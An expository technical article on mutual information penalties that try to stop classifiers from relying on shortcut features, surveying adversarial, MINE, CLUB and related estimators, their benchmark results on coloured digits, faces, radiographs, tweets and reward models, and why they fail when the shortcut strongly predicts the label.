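# Mutual information penalties against shortcut features, and why they fail when the shortcut strongly predicts the label

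## Shortcut attributes, mutual information and the idea of a penalty

A mutual information penalty is a term that researchers add to a classifier's training objective to keep it from relying on a particular property of its input, such as the colour of a handwritten digit or the sex of the patient in an X-ray. The term measures how much information the network's internal features carry about that property, so training has to lower both this information and the classification error. Researchers use such penalties to make predictions fairer between groups of people and to keep them accurate on data where a misleading correlation has disappeared. The penalties tend to help when the property predicts the label only loosely and to fail when it predicts the label very well.

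### Shortcuts, and why ordinary tests miss them

The usual demonstration starts from MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits. In *Learning Not to Learn*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2018) chose ten colours, one for each digit, and tinted every training image with a colour drawn from a normal distribution centred on its digit's colour. A small variance keeps all the threes close to one shade, while a larger one makes the shades of different digits overlap. For the test images, they picked the central colour at random, so colour carried no information about the digit.

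A network can classify the training images correctly by shape or by colour, and the training labels alone do little to favour shape. Kim and colleagues therefore call the problem ill-posed. Many decision boundaries separate the training classes perfectly, and training will probably produce one that uses colour, because colour is easy to extract. The network then does badly on the randomly coloured digits.

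In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails to transfer to more demanding conditions. In their toy example, a small network is trained to tell stars from moons. The stars are always in the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners, and the network learns to classify them by location. It scores well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy falls to chance when the shapes can appear anywhere. A rule based on shape, a rule that counts white pixels (the moons are smaller) and a rule based on location would all have passed the first test, so no amount of testing on data from the same distribution can separate them.

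Average accuracy can hide a classifier's reliance on colour. An image is bias-aligned if it follows the training correlation between colour and class, and bias-conflicting if it goes against it. If 95 percent of the images are bias-aligned, a classifier that uses only colour gets every aligned image right and every conflicting image wrong, so its average accuracy is 95 percent. Held-out images from the same source have the same mix, so its accuracy on them is also 95 percent. The fault shows only when someone scores the conflicting images separately or builds a test set in which colour and class are unrelated.

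### Entropy and mutual information

The target, Y, is the label the classifier should predict. The shortcut attribute, A, is the property that predicts Y in the training data but that the classifier should not use; fairness researchers call it a protected attribute. The representation, Z, is the vector of features the network computes from an input X and passes to its final classification layer.

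Entropy measures uncertainty about a variable:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log p(y), summed over the values of Y.

Entropy is zero when one value is certain and largest when all values are equally likely. With base-2 logarithms, it is measured in bits, and a fair coin has an entropy of one bit. The conditional entropy H(Y|A) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains once A is known. It equals the entropy of Y among examples that share a value of A, averaged over the values of A in proportion to how common they are.

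Mutual information is the difference between the two:

I(Y;A) = H(Y) − H(Y|A) = Σ p(y,a) log [ p(y,a) / (p(y) p(a)) ].

The second form compares the joint distribution of the two variables with the one they would have if they were unrelated. Mutual information is symmetric, never negative, and zero exactly when the variables are independent. The last property is the reason to use it as a penalty. An ordinary correlation coefficient can be zero even when two variables have a strong curved relationship, so if a network kept the attribute in that form, a correlation penalty could miss it.

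Conditional mutual information applies the same measure within each class:

I(Z;A|Y) = Σ p(y) I(Z;A | Y = y).

For the coloured digits, this means measuring how much the features reveal about colour among the threes alone, doing the same for every other digit, and averaging the results.

Li, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2023), in *Information-Theoretic Bounds on The Removal of Attribute-Specific Bias From Neural Networks*, use H(Y|A) to measure bias strength. A low value means a strong bias, because the attribute leaves little uncertainty about the target. At H(Y|A) = 0, which they call extreme bias, the attribute determines the target throughout the training data. They report values in nats (based on natural logarithms), while other papers use bits. One bit is 0.693 nats, so the 0.69 they report for a census dataset, balanced so that sex gives no information about income, is one bit of uncertainty.

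### The penalised objective

Kim and colleagues split the network into a feature extractor f, which produces Z = f(X), and a classifier g, which turns Z into a prediction. Training then solves

minimise over f and g:  E[ loss(Y, g(Z)) ] + λ I(Z;A).

The first term is the usual cross-entropy loss, which is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The number λ sets the weight of the second term. Setting λ to zero gives ordinary training, and as λ grows, a given reduction in I(Z;A) can offset more classification error. Other measures of dependence can replace mutual information without changing the form. For example, *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) splits the representation into one part for the disease and one for the confounding attribute, and adds λ times the dependence between the parts.

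The function g receives only the features Z, not the image, so it can use only the information that Z contains. By the data-processing inequality, no computation on Z can add information about A, so the prediction Ŷ = g(Z) satisfies I(Ŷ;A) ≤ I(Z;A). If the penalty drives I(Z;A) to zero, the prediction is independent of the attribute whatever g does. This is why Kim and colleagues apply the penalty to the features rather than the output. In their example, the penalty adds the prior knowledge that the model should not learn from colour, which should break the tie between rules that fit the training data equally well. The method assumes that the developers know which attribute is the shortcut and have labels or other data describing it for the training images.

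The guarantee holds in only one direction, because features can reveal an attribute that the classifier never uses. In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) argue that people often misread this. If a disease is more common in one group, features that describe only the disease will predict group membership better than chance. A positive I(Z;A) is therefore weak evidence of a shortcut, but the penalty applies to it anyway.

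### Two aims behind one penalty

Fairness researchers want predictions that do not depend inappropriately on attributes such as sex or race. Robustness researchers want a classifier that stays accurate when the correlation between an attribute and the target changes. Makar and D'Amour (2022), in *Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction*, trace the first aim to a principle of non-discrimination and the second to generalisation beyond the training distribution. Researchers have used the same penalty for both aims, but it suits one better than the other.

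Demographic parity, a common fairness criterion, requires a classifier to give positive predictions at the same rate in every group. Parikh and colleagues show that a classifier meets this criterion if its representation Z is independent of A. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) builds on a result by Gupta and colleagues that I(Z;A) is at least as large as a strictly increasing function of the demographic-parity gap. Reducing I(Z;A), even if not to zero, therefore lowers the upper bound on the gap for every classifier later trained on Z.

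Demographic parity forces a classifier to make errors when the target is more common in one group than in the other. If the positive rates are π₀ and π₁, the two groups' error rates sum to at least |π₀ − π₁| for any classifier that satisfies parity. If 30 percent of men and 10 percent of women have a disease, the error rates sum to at least 20 percentage points, however good the images are. On Adult, a census benchmark for predicting income, Parikh and colleagues cut the parity gap from 0.40 to 0.04 by enforcing independence, but the model's AUROC, a measure of how well it ranks positive cases above negative ones, fell from 0.89 to 0.79. Someone who wants parity for its own sake may accept that loss.

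For robustness, the loss would defeat the purpose. Kim and colleagues describe the aim using two datasets, where the attribute and the target share a great deal of information in training and almost none at test time. Makar and D'Amour ask for more. They want the expected loss to stay the same on every population where the link between attribute and target has changed, provided that the overall rate of the target and the way images arise from target and attribute have not. They call this risk invariance. In their example, the target is pneumonia in chest X-rays and the attribute is patient sex. They find that risk invariance conflicts in this setting with making predictions independent of sex overall, but that predictions are risk invariant if they are independent of sex among the sick and also among the healthy. For example, if pneumonia is more common in men, a classifier that detects pneumonia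 perfectly and ignores sex will still flag men more often, so its predictions will not be independent of sex overall.

### An example with two features

In a small example, the target Y is binary and balanced, so H(Y) is one bit. Each input has a shape, which always matches the target, and a colour, which is the attribute A and matches the target with probability r. The value of r therefore sets the strength of the correlation. A classifier that uses shape alone is always right, whatever the value of r, so no failure in this example can come from a lack of usable signal. A classifier that uses colour alone is right with probability r on data like the training data, and half the time when colours are random.

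Once the colour is known, the target is like the toss of a coin with probabilities r and 1 − r. The remaining uncertainty is the binary entropy

h(r) = −r log₂ r − (1 − r) log₂(1 − r),

and so I(Y;A) = 1 − h(r).

| r | Bias-conflicting examples per 1,000 | H(Y\|A), bits | H(Y\|A), nats | I(Y;A), bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 500 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 400 | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.53 |
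| 0.95 | 50 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| 0.99 | 10 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Mutual information rises much faster as r approaches 1. Moving r from 0.5 to 0.6 adds only 0.03 bits, while moving it from 0.9 to 0.99 adds 0.39. A dataset with r = 0.9 also has ten times as many examples that could teach a network to prefer shape as a dataset of the same size with r = 0.99.

### How strong the correlations are in real data

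CelebA, a large collection of celebrity photographs, is a common example. Li and colleagues count heavy makeup in 234 of 84,434 pictures of men (0.28 percent) and 78,156 of 118,165 pictures of women (66 percent). These counts give 0.41 bits of mutual information between makeup and sex, about the same as in the two-feature example at r = 0.86. Sex predicts makeup almost perfectly for men but much less reliably for women.

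Li and colleagues also describe age as a very strong bias in the diagnosis of HIV from brain scans, but the correlation in the underlying data is only moderate. The data come from *Representation Learning with Statistical Independence to Mitigate Bias* (Adeli, Zhao and colleagues, 2019), which used scans of 122 patients with an average age of 51 (standard deviation 8.3) and 223 controls with an average age of 45 (standard deviation 17). The difference in means is statistically significant, but the two age ranges overlap widely. If ages in both groups were normally distributed, age would carry about 0.14 bits of information about the diagnosis, close to r = 0.72. A correlation of that strength can still mislead a network, and the effects of age and HIV are hard to separate in a scan because HIV speeds up the ageing of the brain.

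Radiographs from the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic are the extreme case. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found that many published detectors had learned from data whose positive and negative images came from separate sources. They rebuilt such a dataset from 408 positive images, taken from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 negative images from a single American hospital. Any systematic difference between the sources then correlates perfectly with the diagnosis. Their networks did very well on held-out images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on radiographs from elsewhere. Maps of the image regions that influenced the predictions often highlighted the lettered left and right markers, whose style differed between the sources. In an article from the team's computer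 science school (Allen School, 2021), Janizek explained that such data let a system "learn to recognize datasets instead of learning any true disease pathology".

Both H(Y|A) and I(Y;A) depend on how common the target is, so comparing them across these cases can mislead. For blond hair and sex in CelebA, Li and colleagues give an H(Y|A) of 0.36 nats, which is low mostly because blond hair is rare (2 percent of the men and 24 percent of the women have it). That value is near the one in the two-feature example at r = 0.9, which makes sex look like a stronger predictor than it is. In the COVID-19 data, I(Y;A) is small even though the source fully determines the label, because positive images are so scarce that there is little uncertainty to remove. Dividing I(Y;A) by H(Y) corrects for this. The figures below are calculated from the published counts and rates, assuming normally distributed ages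 for the HIV scans.

| Data | Target | Attribute | I(Y;A), bits | Share of H(Y) that the attribute removes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Heavy makeup | Sex | 0.41 | 43% |
| CelebA | Blond hair | Sex | 0.08 | 14% |
| HIV brain scans | HIV status | Age | 0.14 | 15% |
| COVID-19 radiographs | COVID-19 status | Image source | 0.03 | 100% |

The lower values are probably closer to the norm. *Rethinking Debiasing* (Kuang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared benchmarks for debiasing methods with data that nobody had designed to be biased. It measured how far each value of an attribute shifts the distribution of the target, then counted the share of examples whose attribute value shifts it by more than a set threshold. At a lenient threshold of 0.1, that share was 8 percent for gender and skateboards in COCO, a large set of web photographs, and 15 percent for race and risk level in COMPAS, the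 records of a commercial tool that predicts reoffending. In the benchmarks it was 100 percent, because their makers usually give the favoured combinations more than 95 percent of the examples. The paper argues that this gap is to be expected, because both values of a binary attribute can be strongly predictive only if the attribute and the target occur at nearly the same rate. For the two effects to be equally strong, that rate must also be near one half. The two-feature example has this structure, but real attributes seldom do. The paper names makeup in CelebA as an exception that resembles the benchmarks.

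Their survey covers a handful of datasets, none of them pooled medical collections like the COVID-19 radiographs. Near-perfect correlation seems to arise mostly from pooling or from very small samples. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports a test for differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative COVID-19 radiographs. COVIDx, an early open collection assembled by computer scientists, showed both differences, while three collections curated by medical professionals showed neither. But careful curation does not rule out other shortcuts. When DeGrave and colleagues trained on positive and negative radiographs from a single region of Spain, expecting fewer spurious correlations, performance again dropped sharply on outside images.

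## Explicit penalties: estimating mutual information and pushing it down

Developers cannot compute I(Z;A) directly for a neural network's features because the formula requires the joint distribution of Z and A, and they have only samples from it, consisting of a feature vector and an attribute label for each training image. As Belghazi, Baratin and colleagues (2018) explain in *Mutual Information Neural Estimation*, exact computation is feasible only for discrete variables or for a few families of known distributions, and a representation is usually a vector of many continuous numbers. Dividing each of 100 features into ten intervals would give 10¹⁰⁰ cells, so 60,000 training images would leave nearly all of them empty. Older estimators use such bins or the distances between neighbouring points, and according to Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2020) in *CLUB*, they become unreliable in high dimensions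 and have gradients that are hard to calculate. A penalty needs those gradients, and it needs a fresh estimate after every training step because each change to the encoder (the part of the network that computes Z) changes the distribution of Z.

Explicit penalties deal with this by training a second network to estimate I(Z;A) from samples, while the classifier's training lowers the estimate.

### Predicting the attribute from the features

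Kim and colleagues start from the identity I(Z;A) = H(A) − H(A|Z). The data fix H(A), so lowering the mutual information means raising the conditional entropy H(A|Z). Calculating it requires the true probability of each attribute value given the features, P(A|Z). Kim and colleagues approximate it with an auxiliary network q, which takes the features and outputs a probability for each value of A. The cross-entropy loss of this predictor is

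E[−log q(A|Z)] = H(A|Z) + E[KL(P(A|Z) ‖ q(A|Z))].

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. It is never negative and is zero when the two are the same. The predictor's loss is therefore never below H(A|Z), and it equals H(A|Z) only when q outputs the true probabilities.

The full training problem combines this predictor with the encoder f and the classifier g:

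min over f, g; max over q:  E[loss(Y, g(Z))] + λ E[Σₐ q(a|Z) log q(a|Z)] − μ E[−log q(A|Z)].

The term with weight μ is the negative of q's loss in predicting the attribute. Training adjusts q to lower that loss and f to raise it. The term with weight λ is the negative entropy of q's output. Training lowers this term by changing f while holding q fixed, which favours features that make q's output more uniform. The entropy term is useful because a large loss can also come from confident errors. If q always predicted the wrong one of two colours, its loss would be very high, yet its predictions would reveal the colour perfectly.

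Kim and colleagues train f and q against each other using gradient reversal, a technique that Ganin and Lempitsky introduced in 2015 to adapt classifiers to new kinds of data. A layer between the encoder and the predictor leaves the features unchanged on the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by a negative number on the backward pass. A single backward pass can then improve the predictor while changing the encoder to make the predictor's task harder. Researchers call a predictor in this role an adversary.

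According to Kim and colleagues, the network first learns to classify the digits by colour, the adversary then learns to predict colour from the features, and the encoder gradually stops encoding it. By the end, the adversary predicts colour badly. They attribute this to the features no longer containing enough information about colour, rather than to a badly trained adversary. The adversary's score alone is consistent with either explanation.

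### Scoring real and shuffled pairs

Ragonesi, Volpi and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Unbiased Representations via Mutual Information Backpropagation*, replace the adversary with MINE, the neural estimator that Belghazi and colleagues introduced. Mutual information is the KL divergence between the joint distribution of Z and A and the distribution they would have if they were independent. A theorem of Donsker and Varadhan turns this into a search over functions T that assign a score to each pair of a feature vector and an attribute value. For any such function,

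I(Z;A) ≥ E_real[T(Z,A)] − log E_shuffled[exp T(Z,A)],

and the best possible T makes the two sides equal. The real pairs match each image's features with its own attribute. The shuffled pairs match them with attributes drawn at random from other images in the batch, which imitates independence.

In the two-feature example, suppose the features reveal colour exactly and the two colours are equally common. The features and the colour label then agree in every real pair but in only half of the shuffled pairs. Let T be 0 when they agree and −t when they disagree. The right-hand side of the bound becomes log 2 − log(1 + e⁻ᵗ), which approaches log 2, or one bit, as t grows. If the features contain nothing about colour, real and shuffled pairs have the same distribution, and no choice of T gives a value above zero.

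MINE uses a neural network for T and trains it to raise the bound. Small batches bias the gradients, because the bound contains the logarithm of an average, and Belghazi and colleagues reduce this bias by using a moving average across batches. Ragonesi and colleagues then repeat two steps:

1. With the encoder fixed, update T several times to tighten the bound (80 times for the coloured digits).
2. With T fixed, update the encoder once to lower the classification loss plus λ times the estimate, and update the classifier to lower the classification loss alone.

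They found this worked best with discrete attributes, low-dimensional features and large batches. They also had to limit the size of the penalty's gradients, which could otherwise far outweigh those from the classification loss.

Choosing λ is difficult for every method of this kind because developers usually choose such settings by accuracy on held-out data from the same source, which would favour a classifier that uses the shortcut. Ragonesi and colleagues take the highest λ at which the network still fits the training data and the estimated mutual information still falls. On digits with two levels of colour variance, raising λ from 0 to 0.5 and then to 1 lowered the estimate and raised accuracy on randomly coloured test images, but made training less stable. The rule has the advantage of needing no unbiased data. However, it depends entirely on the estimate, so a setting that only caused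 MINE to miss the colour information would look as good as one that removed it.

### Penalising dependence between two representations

Cross-sample adversarial debiasing (CSAD) measures dependence between two sets of features instead of between features and attribute labels (Zhu, Zheng and colleagues, *Learning Bias-Invariant Representation by Cross-Sample Mutual Information Minimization*, 2021). A shared encoder feeds one branch that produces a target representation for classifying the digit and another that produces a bias representation for predicting its colour. An estimator M scores how strongly a target representation and a bias representation are associated.

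Each round of training has four steps. The encoder and the target branch learn to classify the digit. The bias branch learns to extract colour from the shared features, without changing the encoder. The estimator learns to give high scores to related pairs and low scores to unrelated ones. Finally, the encoder changes to lower the dependence the estimator has found. After training, developers discard the bias branch and the estimator.

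CSAD also changes what counts as a related pair. Kim and colleagues and Ragonesi and colleagues match the features of a red zero with the colour of that same image. Zhu, Zheng and colleagues argue that removing this link can leave the features associated with nearby colours such as pink or ruby. CSAD therefore matches the target representation of one image with the bias representation of any image that has a similar attribute. For the coloured digits, that means a difference of at most one unit in each colour channel. Writing i and j for two images, the estimator maximises

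−log(1 + E_related[exp(−M(i,j))]) − log(1 + E_unrelated[exp M(i,j)]).

This quantity equals −2 log 2 when the two representations are independent and approaches zero when M separates related from unrelated pairs perfectly, so it is not mutual information in bits. Training the encoder to lower it still pushes the representations toward independence, which is enough for a penalty. The full method also compares which images are neighbours under each representation, to make an image's colour harder to guess from the images closest to it.

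All three methods improve accuracy on the coloured digits. The results below are accuracy, in percent, on test images with random colours, with the strongest training bias on the left.

| Method | Variance 0.02 | Variance 0.03 | Variance 0.04 | Variance 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 47.6 | 66.4 | 78.5 | 87.0 |
| Kim and colleagues | 81.8 | 91.1 | 93.6 | 95.5 |
| Ragonesi and colleagues | 86.4 | 95.9 | 97.5 | 98.2 |
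| CSAD | 94.3 | 97.0 | 98.1 | 98.5 |

All the penalties improve greatly on ordinary training, but their ranking is less certain. Each later paper copied its rivals' published results instead of rerunning their methods. At a variance of 0.02, the accuracy of Ragonesi and colleagues' method had a standard deviation of 5.2 points over three runs, which is larger than its lead over Kim and colleagues' method. CSAD's lead also has several sources. It reached 89.6 percent with its two branches and a standard estimator, and 93.3 percent when the cross-sample estimator replaced the standard one.

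### Why a low estimate is weak evidence

The adversary and MINE both produce lower bounds on mutual information. The adversary's bound is H(A) minus the predictor's cross-entropy loss, which falls short of I(Z;A) by exactly the predictor's error in KL divergence. A lower bound is suitable for increasing mutual information, because a high value proves that the true value is at least as high. But a low value doesn't show that the features are independent of the attribute, since the second network may have failed to find the dependence.

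Cheng and colleagues therefore argue that lower bounds do not suit minimisation, and they propose the contrastive log-ratio upper bound, CLUB:

I_CLUB = E_real[log p(A|Z)] − E_shuffled[log p(A|Z)].

CLUB compares the log-probability of the correct attribute with that of an attribute taken from another image. The difference between CLUB and the true mutual information is the average over A of log p(A) − E_Z[log p(A|Z)]. Since p(A) is the average of p(A|Z) over the features, and the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, this difference cannot be negative, and it is zero only if Z and A are independent. CLUB is therefore never smaller than the mutual information, so if it were driven to zero, the features would contain no information about the attribute.

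However, CLUB uses the true probabilities p(A|Z), which are unknown for a trained encoder, so in practice a predictor q replaces them. Cheng and colleagues prove that this learned version is still an upper bound if the distribution implied by q is closer, in KL divergence, to the true joint distribution than to the distribution under independence. Otherwise, the estimate's error is smaller than the KL divergence between the true probabilities and q, which is small only when q is accurate.

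Suppose again that the features reveal colour exactly, so the true mutual information is one bit, and that q always assigns the same probability to the correct colour. We can then calculate the two estimates directly.

| Probability q gives the correct colour | H(A) minus the predictor's loss, bits | Learned CLUB, bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| 0.8 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 1.58 |
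| 0.99 | 0.99 | 3.31 |

In this example, the learned CLUB estimate is an upper bound only once q assigns the correct colour a probability of at least 0.8. A predictor that always assigns each colour a probability of 0.5 gives an estimate of zero under either method, even though the features contain all the information about colour. CLUB therefore helps when the predictor is good, but not when it has stopped working.

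The experiments in *CLUB* favour the CLUB estimator, but they do not show that upper bounds are better in general. On variables with a known mutual information of between 2 and 10 nats, MINE and other lower bounds mostly underestimated it, while CLUB overestimated it but had the smallest overall error. Cheng and colleagues then used each estimator to separate image content from style, training on labelled MNIST digits and testing on digits over coloured backgrounds. The fastest version of CLUB reached 94.6 percent accuracy and MINE 88.4 percent, but two other upper bounds reached only about 76 percent. In a further test, CLUB with a learned predictor slightly outperformed CLUB with the true probabilities, so better accuracy does not prove that an estimate is better. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the extra noise from the learned predictor helped the classifier to generalise.

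### Limits set by the number of samples

Belghazi and colleagues supported MINE with a theorem stating that a moderate number of samples is enough for an accurate estimate. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, found an error in the proof and established a general limit. If any method takes N samples and, whatever the distribution, returns a number below the true mutual information with probability at least 0.99, then for N of at least 50 that number is at most 2 ln N + 5 nats with probability at least 0.96. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) restates the limit in terms of sample size, which must grow exponentially with the mutual information.

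The difficulty comes from the average of exp T over shuffled pairs in the Donsker–Varadhan bound, which a few very rare pairs with enormous scores can dominate. A sample of N pairs will often miss an event with probability 1/N, so a cautious estimate must allow for such pairs even when none appear in the sample.

This limit matters little for most shortcut attributes. Mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of the attribute, which is at most 0.69 nats for a binary attribute and 2.3 nats for one with ten values, far below the theorem's ceiling of about 27 nats for 60,000 training images. The theorem is more relevant to high-dimensional attributes and to methods such as CSAD that compare two continuous representations. When a penalty fails on a binary attribute such as sex, the second network or its training is the more likely cause. The theorem also concerns proofs that mutual information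 is large, but checking a penalty requires proof that it is small.

### What a fresh probe finds

A simple check is to freeze the encoder after training and train a new classifier (a probe) to predict the attribute from the features. Elazar and Goldberg (2018) did this in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, using networks trained on about 160,000 tweets to predict either a tweet's sentiment, derived from its emojis, or whether it mentioned another user. An adversary with gradient reversal was supposed to remove the tweet author's race (approximated by dialect), gender or age. They balanced the data so that the attribute carried no information about the task and guessing would be right half the time.

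During training, the adversary's accuracy fell to about 50 percent, as expected if the information had been removed. In the sentiment task, it was 49.0 percent after 50 passes through the data, but a new probe with the same architecture, trained and tested on the same tweets, reached 56.0 percent.

| Task | Attribute | Probe accuracy without an adversary | Probe accuracy after adversarial training |
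|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

The adversary removed some of the information about race but very little about gender or age, although its own accuracy was near chance in every case. A lack of capacity cannot fully explain why the adversary missed this information, because the probe that recovered it had the same architecture. Overfitting does not explain it either, because probes could still recover the attributes from the tweets the encoder had trained on.

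Elazar and Goldberg then tried to strengthen the adversary. Larger adversaries and heavier penalties helped only in some settings, and a penalty weight of 5 stopped the sentiment classifier from learning at all. Using five adversaries at once lowered the probe's accuracy on race in the sentiment task to 54.8 percent, but with ten the main task failed. They also unbalanced the data so that race and sentiment were correlated. On that data, the probe's accuracy on race was 73.5 percent without an adversary and 60.6 percent with one, and larger adversaries increased the leakage. They recommend checking the features with a separately trained probe, preferably on unseen data, and never relying on the adversary's score.

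*Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, 2019), which Elazar co-wrote, returned to the mention task and found that the probes generalised poorly to new tweets, whether from the same source or from elsewhere. So did a probe trained on a network without an adversary. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the probes had relied on correlations specific to one sample of data. This weakens the evidence that the adversary left much usable information behind, at least in that task. In the sentiment task, Elazar and Goldberg had reported a probe accuracy of 59.7 percent on 166,000 tweets that played no part in the adversarial training. Even that accuracy shows only that the mutual information is at least about 0.03 bits. A probe's failure on new data does not prove that the features are free of demographic information, because the probe itself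 may be weak.

Ragonesi and colleagues argue that MINE avoids the main weakness of adversaries. An adversary trained to its optimum leaves the encoder with gradients close to zero, so developers have to stop training it early and balance it carefully against the encoder. They argue that MINE does not compete with the encoder and can train to convergence before every encoder update. They found that more MINE updates generally gave better results.

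If the adversary in the tweet experiments fell behind because the encoder kept changing, many estimator updates per step should help. Elazar and Goldberg tried restarting the adversary at intervals and training it for a while before it influenced the encoder. Neither remedy improved on their other methods, but both are weaker measures than 80 updates before every step.

The claim that MINE does not compete with the encoder is harder to accept, because the method's objective trains T to maximise the estimate and the encoder to minimise it. Convergence also means only that T has reached the highest score its architecture and data allow, so the estimate can still be too low. The stronger evidence for the method is its accuracy on randomly coloured digits, which does not depend on MINE's estimate being accurate.

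### Hospital records and reward models

Researchers still use these estimators, sometimes without any attribute labels. In *Robust Multimodal Representation Learning in Healthcare*, Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2026) predict outcomes such as death in hospital from several kinds of patient data. Their network has two streams. One is trained with the usual cross-entropy loss, and the other with a loss that gives more weight to examples the network already predicts well, on the assumption that patterns that are easy to learn are often shortcuts. A penalty modelled on MINE reduces the dependence between the streams.

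On MIMIC-IV, a large set of hospital records from Boston, adding the penalty raised the AUROC for predicting death from 0.895 to 0.911 with one base model and from 0.905 to 0.922 with another. The gain is consistent across datasets, but the tests do not vary a known shortcut, so they cannot show that the penalty removed one. Unlike MINE, the method forms shuffled pairs only from patients with different outcomes, so T can separate real from shuffled pairs just by checking whether the two streams indicate the same outcome. The penalty therefore targets information about the label that the streams share, and its value is no longer a bound on their mutual information.

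Reward models can also learn shortcuts. A reward model scores a language model's answers, and developers train it on pairs of answers in which people have marked the better one. They then train the language model to produce answers that score higher. People tend to prefer detailed answers, which tend to be long, so a reward model can learn to favour length.

*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) applies the learned version of CLUB to this problem. For each pair, the attribute A records only whether the preferred answer is the longer one, because predicting exact word counts from the features proved too hard. A small network predicts A from the difference between the two answers' last-layer features in the reward model. Training alternates between improving this predictor and updating the reward model to rank answers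 correctly while lowering the CLUB estimate. Earlier methods penalised only the ordinary correlation between score and length.

On a benchmark for reward models, the correlation between length and score fell modestly, from 0.533 to 0.468. This was the lowest value among the methods compared, but length still accounted for 22 percent of the variation in scores, down from 28 percent. Some of the remaining correlation may be legitimate, since longer answers can be better. The binary attribute also ignores how much longer one answer is, and the learned CLUB may have underestimated the dependence. A language model trained with the new reward model wrote shorter answers, averaging 679 tokens (word fragments) against 754 for the baseline. Its average accuracy over nine benchmarks was 66.2 percent, compared with 63.3 percent for a model trained with a popular open reward model.

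Li, Cheng and colleagues also planted two shortcuts of their own. In one experiment, they added the phrase "Yes, you are right." to one answer in some of the training pairs, then tested the reward models on pairs in which the worse answer began with it. When 80 percent of the training pairs contained the phrase, and it was in the preferred answer in 70 percent of those, test accuracy was 79.7 percent after ordinary training and 86.2 percent with the penalty. This is a clear gain, but against a weak shortcut. Within the altered pairs, the phrase matches the preference as often as colour matches the target in the two-feature example at r = 0.7, which amounts to 0.12 bits. The phrase was no stronger a predictor in any of their other settings.

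The other planted shortcut was formatting. They added pairs in which a bold or bulleted answer was falsely labeled as the better one. An ordinary reward model then preferred bold text 89.0 percent of the time and lists 92.5 percent, and the penalty reduced these figures to 51.2 and 52.0 percent, close to the ideal of 50. Formatting determined the label in the added pairs, but those pairs made up only about 2 percent of the training data, so the reward model could learn people's preferences from tens of thousands of other pairs.

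## Implicit penalties: losses said to reduce mutual information indirectly

Some debiasing methods never estimate mutual information. Li and colleagues classify four of them as lowering it implicitly, through a substitute loss: BlindEye, EnD, domain-independent training and Learning from Failure. They also test a fifth, bias-contrastive learning. The five methods change different parts of training, and only BlindEye's loss has a direct mathematical link to I(Z;A). Most of the five depend heavily on the few training examples that go against the bias.

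### Making an attribute classifier uncertain

BlindEye comes from Alvi, Zisserman and Nellåker (2018), in *Turning a Blind Eye*. Like the adversarial method of Kim and colleagues, it trains a second classifier q to predict the attribute from the features. In alternate steps, the encoder learns to lower the target loss plus a multiple of a confusion loss:

−(1/K) Σ log q(a|Z), summed over the K values of the attribute.

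This equals log K plus the KL divergence from q's output to the uniform distribution, so it is smallest when q gives every value the same probability. If q outputs the true probabilities and the attribute values are equally common, reaching this minimum on every image means Z and A are independent. Alvi and colleagues weight examples by the inverse frequency of their class, which extends the argument to values that are not equally common. As with an adversary, the conclusion does not follow if q is a poor classifier.

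BlindEye needs attribute labels, but they can come from separate images that have no target labels. Alvi and colleagues combined three face datasets and removed three attributes at a time. In a network trained to predict age, the best attribute classifier's accuracy at predicting sex fell from 99 to 56 percent, where chance is 50. Across all their tasks, accuracy fell to within five points of chance in 9 of 12 cases.

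*Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition* (Wang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019) reports a less favourable test. The task was to classify small photographs into ten kinds of object. In training, 95 percent of the images in five classes were in colour, and 95 percent of those in the other five were greyscale. On test images without this correlation, accuracy was 88.5 percent with ordinary training and 83.8 percent with the confusion loss. After adversarial training, a linear probe could still tell colour from greyscale images 78.2 percent of the time, down from 99.0 percent.

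Wang and colleagues then trained a classifier on colour images alone, so it had no such correlation to learn. A linear probe on its features could still separate colour from greyscale images with 82 percent accuracy. They conclude that features useful for recognising objects also contain information about the attribute, so training the network to remove that information harms recognition.

### Changing the angles between features

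EnD, short for "entangling and disentangling", dispenses with the second classifier. Tartaglione, Barbano and Grangetto (2021), in *EnD*, consider direct minimisation of mutual information too hard and instead change the angles between feature vectors. They scale each vector to unit length and add two terms to the loss, both of which require attribute labels:

- The disentangling term is the average absolute cosine between images with the same attribute. Lowering it pushes their features towards right angles.
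- The entangling term is one minus the average cosine between images with the same target but different attributes. Lowering it pulls their features together.

Li and colleagues call EnD implicit on the grounds that its disentangling term raises H(Z|A), the entropy of the features given the attribute. But I(Z;A) = H(Z) − H(Z|A), so this reduces the mutual information only if H(Z) rises by less than H(Z|A) does.

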